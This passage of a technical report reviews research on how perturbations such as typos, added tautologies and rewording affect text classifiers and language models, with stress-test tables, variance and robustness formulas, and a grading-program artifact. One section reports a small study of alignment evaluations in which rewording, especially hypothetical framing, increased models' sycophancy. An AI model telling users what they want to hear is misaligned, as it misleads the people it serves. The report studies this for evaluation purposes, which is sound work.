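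The other three errors seem harmless on average, but each can affect only some of the questions. The program swapped words that sound the same only if they were on a prepared list, and only questions with English words can have an English word typed in Japanese mode. If many questions stayed the same, the averages understate the harm to those that changed. The models did answer some badly damaged questions correctly, including one in which "currently" had become "original sin".

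### Separating wording from difficulty

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions every time or on different ones depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of its wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The first term measures how much the success rate varies between questions. The second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

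Suppose a model answers two questions correctly in every version, a third in half of its versions and a fourth in none. Wording accounts for 0.0625 of the total variance of 0.234, so the brittleness score is 27%. Across all the perturbations, including typos, the score was about 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

A high brittleness score doesn't mean that answers change often. If a model always gets 99 of 100 questions right and gets the last one right half the time, its brittleness is about 50%, because there is hardly any other variation. Comparing two models' scores can therefore be misleading if their accuracies are very different. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording, and they treat the part due to wording as an upper bound. Changes from one wrong answer to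 another don't count towards the score.

### Answering at once and reasoning first

A model that writes out its reasoning could work out what a misspelt word means before choosing an answer. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning, and combined the results for typos, extra spaces and the deletion of common words such as "of".

| | Original | Altered | Points lost |
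| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers at once | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| Reasons first | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Random typos raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. The increase was 0.41 percentage points smaller with reasoning, a small but statistically significant difference.

The alterations may cause errors partly by damaging the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning on altered questions 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, and higher-rated reasoning was more often followed by a correct answer. This doesn't prove that worse reasoning caused the errors, because a confusing question could cause both.

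The Japanese results are similar. Three of the 11 models reasoned before answering. Replacing a letter lowered their accuracy by about 8 points on average, and that of the others by about 6. These losses were 17% and 20% of the accuracy above guessing, respectively. The two groups also differ in size and training, and a limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some of the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

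### A gain caused by the grading program

Typos sometimes appear to improve a model's performance. In an experiment with BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, raising the typo rate to 16% lowered Claude Opus's accuracy by 9% and raised Claude Haiku's by 22%. Both models had extended thinking switched off.

The experimenters first suspected that text that was harder to read made Haiku put in more effort, as difficult fonts are said to do for human readers. They used output length as a rough measure of effort, but it fell as typos increased. They then tested other small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. None of them improved with typos, although two versions of Haiku did. Typos made Haiku worse on two other test sets, one of general reasoning and one of science questions.

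The grading program caused the gain in Haiku's score. The models often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the program graded only the last. As typos increased, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed fewer good answers. When the experimenters graded every block, the gain disappeared. They concluded that Haiku's formatting had changed, not its ability. Changing only the grading program raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%.

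Testing more models and tasks showed that the gain was unusual, but explaining it required a control on the grading. The simplest control is to grade the same replies by a second rule and see whether the gain remains.

Prompted classifiers can show the same kind of false gain. Suppose a model answers a clean negative review with "Negative, though some viewers may feel positive", and a program records the last label, "positive". If typos lead the model to reply only "Negative", its measured accuracy goes up. Mibayashi and Ohshima also used the last answer when their program found several, so changes in format could have affected their scores. It would help to report how many replies contain no label, one label or several, before and after adding typos.

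Classification is safer than coding in one respect, because its output doesn't have to reproduce the input. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, Romanou and colleagues found that changes to words lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run.

### Rewording alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by being honest. A five-day project in 2026 examined whether the results depend on prompt wording. Its hypotheses were that larger models would be less sensitive to wording and that deeper changes, such as a different tone, would have more effect than surface changes such as typos.

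The project tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model wrote 26 variations of each prompt. The results supported neither hypothesis. Effects differed between models and between evaluations, with no clear trend by model capability or depth of rewording.

Wording still seemed to matter in the sycophancy test, where almost all the models' behavior changed more when the prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was run again. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern.

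The experiment was too small to rule out either hypothesis. It used only two or three original prompts per evaluation, with 20 runs of each original and four of each variation. If a model behaves honestly half the time, the share of honest answers in four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of typos.

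## What failures on altered inputs say about distribution shift

A classifier that fails on repeated, prefixed or misspelt text might also fail on text from a new source, but the first failure doesn't prove the second. Some of the most useful evidence comes from natural language inference, where researchers have tested the same classifiers on artificially altered sentences and on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

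### The 2018 stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, altered sentence pairs from the inference dataset MNLI. The first sentence in each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Each pair is labeled "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral".

The researchers first examined the mistakes of a leading model. In 29% of them, the model seemed to rely on how many words the two sentences shared, and in 13% a negation word seemed to have misled it. Four of their tests are close to the perturbations in this report:

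- **Single tautology:** "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis.
- **Negated tautology:** "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis.
- **Repeated tautology:** "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise.
- **Misspelling:** two neighbouring letters swapped, or one letter replaced with its keyboard neighbour, in one word of the hypothesis.

Adding a tautology can't change the correct label, because a tautology is always true. People still gave the original label 91% of the time with the single tautology and 85% with the repeated one, rates similar to the usual agreement on unaltered pairs. The first two tests resemble adding a fixed prefix, except that the phrase comes at the end. The third repeats an irrelevant phrase rather than the text itself.

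These are the accuracies of the six classifiers, where guessing would give about 33%:

| Classifier | Original | Single tautology | Negated tautology | Repeated tautology | Misspelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacked recurrent network | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention network | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
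| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Plain recurrent network | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| Summed word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

The single tautology mostly pushed answers towards "neutral", much as a constant shift from a prefix would. In the gated-attention network, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33% to 85% of all errors.

The negated tautology lowered accuracy by increasing wrong answers of "neutral", probably because the extra words made the two sentences look less alike. The researchers had expected "not" to trigger more wrong answers of "contradiction", but those didn't increase. A stress test that lowers accuracy may therefore reveal a different weakness from the one it is named after.

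### The same tests on transformers

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran these tests on the large versions of three transformers:

| Classifier | Original | Single tautology | Negated tautology | Repeated tautology | Misspelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
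| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |

Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks. That holds for the repeated tautology, but not clearly for the single one, where BERT lost 47% of its accuracy above chance, RoBERTa 45% and the plain recurrent network only 36%.

The same phrase also caused different kinds of errors in different transformers. Most of BERT's and XLNet's errors were entailments labelled "neutral", while most of RoBERTa's were neutral pairs labelled "entailment".

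The researchers then varied the number of tautologies given to XLNet. Adding one to the end of the hypothesis lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but adding more copies brought it back up, almost to its original level by the fifth. Adding tautologies to the premise did little harm, however many there were. Making a text stranger doesn't always make it harder to classify, so we can't rank stress tests by how odd their inputs look to us. The experiment doesn't explain the recovery, but XLNet may treat one extra clause as part of the claim and five as filler.

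The researchers also tested the transformers with the premise removed. The models scored about 35%, no better than always choosing the most common label, which the researchers take as evidence that these models use both sentences. But a pair without a premise is unlike anything in the training data, so a model might give all such pairs the same label even if it relies heavily on the hypothesis in ordinary pairs.

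### Training on a few altered examples

A classifier may fail a stress test because its training data contained nothing similar, or because it can't learn to handle the change. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these causes apart. They train a classifier on the original data, then continue training it on a small number of altered examples and test it again on both kinds of text.

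The result depends on how much of the accuracy gap closes:

share of gap closed = (altered accuracy after − altered accuracy before) / (original accuracy − altered accuracy before).

If a classifier scores 75% on original text and 55% on altered text, and the extra training raises the second score to 73%, it has closed 18/20, or 90%, of the gap. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Altered text | Original text | Their interpretation |
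| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap closes | Accuracy holds | The original training data lacked variety |
| Gap remains | Accuracy holds | The model has a more basic weakness |
| Any result | Accuracy falls | The altered set conflicts with the original data in some way |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" reports tests of two inference models that predate the widespread use of transformers, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. On the single and negated tautologies, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap between its original and altered test performance after fine-tuning on only 100 altered examples, less than 0.03% of its original training set. Neither model improved much on misspellings or the repeated tautology.

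We can learn little about ESIM from the result for the repeated tautology, because the initial gap was only 2.5 points and a one-point change would have been 40% of it.

The misspelling result has several possible explanations. A tautology is the same phrase every time, so a model can learn to ignore it from 100 examples, whereas 100 misspellings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Some typos also destroy information that training cannot restore. Liu and colleagues tried a version of ESIM that reads characters as well as words, and it adapted no better, which suggests that the problem goes beyond unfamiliar words.

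The third outcome can occur when the altered set has a shortcut. In a test of reasoning about numbers, 100 examples closed ESIM's whole gap but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs. The model probably hadn't learned arithmetic, since three simple rules were enough to score over 80%. About 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". Similarly, a reading-comprehension model closed more than 60% of its gap on passages with a misleading last sentence, probably by learning to ignore that sentence. The method also fails if nearly all the altered examples have the same label, since the model can learn to give that label every time.

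Even when the gap closes, the classifier may have learned to ignore only one phrase. Naik and colleagues had already retrained the plain recurrent network on data that included a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. The retrained network scored only 49.0% with a new tautology, "green is not red".

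These results are consistent with two explanations of the original failure. The training data may have had a small gap that a few examples could fix, or the classifier may be vulnerable to any irrelevant phrase it hasn't seen, and new data sources are full of unfamiliar phrases. Fixing the failure for one phrase doesn't show which explanation is correct. A better test would be to train the classifier on several phrases and measure its accuracy on others it hasn't seen.

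Later work helps explain why some gaps close more easily than others. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) tested four neural models with eight perturbations on three datasets. The perturbations that a model most easily learned to recognise tended to harm it most, and adding altered examples to the training data helped most against those. A fixed phrase is among the easiest perturbations to recognise, so it probably fits this pattern.

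For misspellings in a transformer, the closest comparison is Brom and Weigang's encoder, which recovered about half of the performance it had lost after training on altered requests. Training can therefore close at least part of the gap, but they altered half of the training set, so their result doesn't show whether altering a small share would help.

### New genres and added phrases

MNLI allows a direct comparison between a stress test and a natural shift. It has one test set from the same genres as the training data and another from different genres. The 2018 and 2020 experiments used both.

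Moving to new genres changed the nine classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pairs by at most 0.9 points, while adding "and true is true" lowered it by 10 to 27 points. A classifier can therefore fail badly on altered text yet lose almost no accuracy on real text from a new source. The change of genre was mild, though, because crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both the familiar and the new genres, so these results don't show that the classifiers would stay accurate on every new source.

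Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in a much larger comparison, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They collected the pairs of training and test sets that researchers had used to study robustness between 2020 and 2022, then fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 14 pairs with test data from a different source, at least one model scored over 90% on data from the training source and lost no more than 3 points on data from the other source.

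Models trained on MNLI did well on its unfamiliar genres and on SNLI, an older inference dataset, but badly on DNLI, which uses dialogue. They also failed some tests designed to be difficult. On Naik and colleagues' stress tests, the best model on each part scored between 76.8% (14.4 points below its ordinary accuracy) and 90.6% (0.9 points below). These figures are optimistic because the best model could differ between tests.

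Sentiment classifiers did well on difficult test sets. The best lost 2.1 points on one set of film reviews and 0.3 on another. People had made small edits to these reviews that reversed their sentiment, so the results don't show how the classifiers handle typos, prefixes or repeated text.

Gupta and colleagues warn that difficult test sets may not represent ordinary changes such as a new genre, and that old tests can become too easy to be informative. Their results are three years old and don't include the largest models of the time, so they are better evidence about the tests than about current classifiers.

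### Evidence from image classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. It tested 204 image classifiers trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet collection. The artificial changes included blur, noise and adversarial edits, while the natural ones used unmodified images from other sources.

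A more accurate classifier usually does better on new data too, so the researchers wanted a measure of robustness that didn't simply reward accuracy. They define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β gives the new accuracy that is typical of ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy.

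Suppose classifiers that score 80% on the standard set usually score 70% on the new one, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. A classifier that goes from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of +5 points, and one that goes from 90% to 76% has one of −4 points, but the second is still slightly more accurate on the new set. In the comparison of BERT and PIXEL on misspelt text, PIXEL likewise lost less accuracy but usually still scored lower.

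Taori and colleagues compared image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, noise and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for adversarial edits. Robustness to corruptions therefore explains about 6% of the variation in effective robustness between classifiers, and robustness to adversarial edits explains almost none.

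The correlations are weak partly because there was little variation to predict. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and even the best of the highly accurate classifiers beat the trend by only about 2 points. Still, a robustness score that predicts so little wouldn't help anyone choose a classifier for such data.

Image classifiers that were robust to blur or changes in brightness tended to do better on new datasets, but training on these changes didn't produce the same benefit. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two methods based on artificial changes did help, beating the trend by 11.2 points. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that a carefully chosen set of corruptions predicted natural robustness better than existing sets.

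Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and even that didn't always work. Gupta and colleagues found something similar for text. A model trained on a higher-quality inference dataset did well on several tests that models trained on older datasets failed.

Image results may not hold for text, where changing one letter can change the meaning. But Taori and colleagues note that Belinkov and Bisk also found limited transfer between artificial and natural word substitutions in text. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, called for more systematic work on the link between the two kinds of change. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) left artificial changes out of its experiments because they don't accurately reflect performance on real data, although it describes them as useful for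 diagnosis.

Mismatches arise partly because experimenters often choose the severity of an artificial change for convenience. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading comprehension, used the software's default rate of 30% for artificial changes. Desai and colleagues found typos in only 2% to 3% of words in film reviews.

### Natural rewording compared with typos

A classifier that handles typos well may still misclassify a text that expresses the same idea in different words. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared typos and rewording on the same texts. GPT-4o made the changes, and people checked whether the altered texts were fluent and whether their correct labels had changed.

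The researchers tested three fine-tuned models (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five prompted language models on several tasks, with about 100 texts for each kind of change. They measured the share of texts on which the answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The next table averages this share over the eight models for three tasks: sentiment, spotting contradictions in dialogue, and coreference, which here means choosing the person a pronoun refers to.

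| Change | Sentiment | Dialogue | Coreference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelling | 2.1% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Punctuation | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Active to passive voice | 6.8% | 6.6% | 26.2% |
| Casual style | 5.5% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| Singaporean English | 6.5% | 11.1% | 15.8% |

Rewording did more harm than misspelling on all three tasks, which shows that a classifier can pass a light typo test and still be sensitive to ordinary variation in how people write. But rewording also changed more of the text. A misspelling affects a letter or two, while a change of style or dialect can affect the whole sentence, so the comparison doesn't show that natural changes are worse than random ones of the same size.

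Negation had an even larger effect, at 19.1% for sentiment, but it reversed the correct label in about half of the sentiment examples, so a robust classifier had to change its answer in those cases.

We used the published figures to compare the eight models' instability under misspelling with their instability under casual rewording. The correlation is 0.84 for sentiment, 0.40 for dialogue and 0.13 for coreference. A typo test may therefore be a reasonable guide to some natural changes in sentiment analysis but a poor one in other tasks.

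This check is rough because it covers only eight models and a small number of texts. BERT's rate was 4% for misspelt sentiment examples (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and 9% for casual style (95% interval 4.8% to 16.2%). GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also sampled their answers at random, so some of their answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the wording.

Increasing model size reduced failures on misspellings more than failures on negation. On mathematics problems, going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion one reduced the failure rate from 10% to 2% for misspellings, but only from 22% to 17% for negation. The 405-billion version was no better than the 70-billion one on either. Testing only typos would therefore greatly overstate how much more robust the larger models were.

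### Unfamiliar statements inside language models

Artificial and natural changes might cause failures for the same reason if both make text less familiar to the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for this effect inside ten open language models. They gave the models true and false statements and trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the true from the false using the models' internal vectors. They also asked each model directly and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

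They then altered the statements by adding typos or extra punctuation, using unusual word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score meant that truth had become harder to read from the vectors, not just that a probe trained on ordinary text didn't work on altered text.

To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity:

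PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives each of the four words in "predictable with no fun" a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo reduces the last probability to 1/10,000, the perplexity rises to about 56. For one family of models with public training data, the researchers confirmed that statements with low perplexity tended to contain phrases that were common in that data.

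On simple factual statements, all three methods separated true from false almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring at least 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised perplexity. They also fell on three harder question sets and in most of the other models. On exam questions, the decline was about as steep for the questions the model answered correctly as for the full set, so a correct answer to the standard wording doesn't guarantee a stable internal representation.

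The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact slopes. For the same model, type of probe and question set, the paper reports a slope of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The effect of model size also depended on the method. The largest Llama declined most sharply with one type of probe, but larger models did slightly better when asked directly.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Translation lowered the scores without a measurable rise in perplexity, and exam topics with higher perplexity weren't consistently less robust. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how familiar repeated text is. A language model can easily predict most of a second copy from the first, so doubling a review lowers its average perplexity even though hardly anyone writes that way.

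The study supports the idea that some artificial changes harm performance by making text less like the model's training data. It doesn't establish that natural text unlike the training data has the same effect. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to send text with random punctuation, and say that less common but natural phrasing would be a better test. They didn't use it because such phrasing is hard to generate reliably without changing the meaning.

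### What a simple test can establish

Simple perturbations are most useful for disproving specific claims. If a developer claims that a classifier ignores a header, one case where adding the header changes the predicted label disproves the claim. A failure on text from a new website is harder to trace to a single cause.

An altered input is a fair test of a classifier only if its correct label stays the same. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check examples from five adversarial attacks and found that the correct label had often changed. For three of the attacks, it had changed in about 40% of MNLI examples on average. They estimate that GPT-4's judgments were wrong 10% to 20% of the time, so the exact rate is uncertain, but many apparent failures were probably reasonable answers for the altered text.

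A changed answer can also be a correction, as the gains from repeated prompts show.

Passing a test supports only a narrow conclusion. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen reviews changes label when its text is repeated once, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar reviews would change label. We can't infer from this how the classifier handles slang, sarcasm or a new product category.

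The practical cost of a failure depends on how often the classifier will receive such inputs. If dᵢ is the accuracy lost on inputs with change i, and fᵢ is the share of inputs with that change, the overall loss is

Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

provided that each input has at most one of the changes. Suppose doubling a review costs 20 points of accuracy but only one review in 10,000 is doubled. The overall loss is 0.002 points. If 30% of reviews contain typos that cost 2 points, the loss is 0.6 points, or 300 times as much.

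The frequency of altered inputs can change. A prefix that was once unusual becomes common if a company's software starts adding it to every message. A spammer who discovers that doubling a message gets it past the filter will send more doubled messages. Tests on rare inputs are therefore more valuable when someone has a reason to exploit a failure.

To measure how well a classifier works on a new source, a developer needs labelled text from that source. A sample of 400 texts is enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy. If the classifier labels 85% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 points, so a fall from 95% would be clear, but a fall from 87% might be chance. Testing several classifiers on both this sample and altered text would also show whether the ones that do best on altered text do best on the new source.
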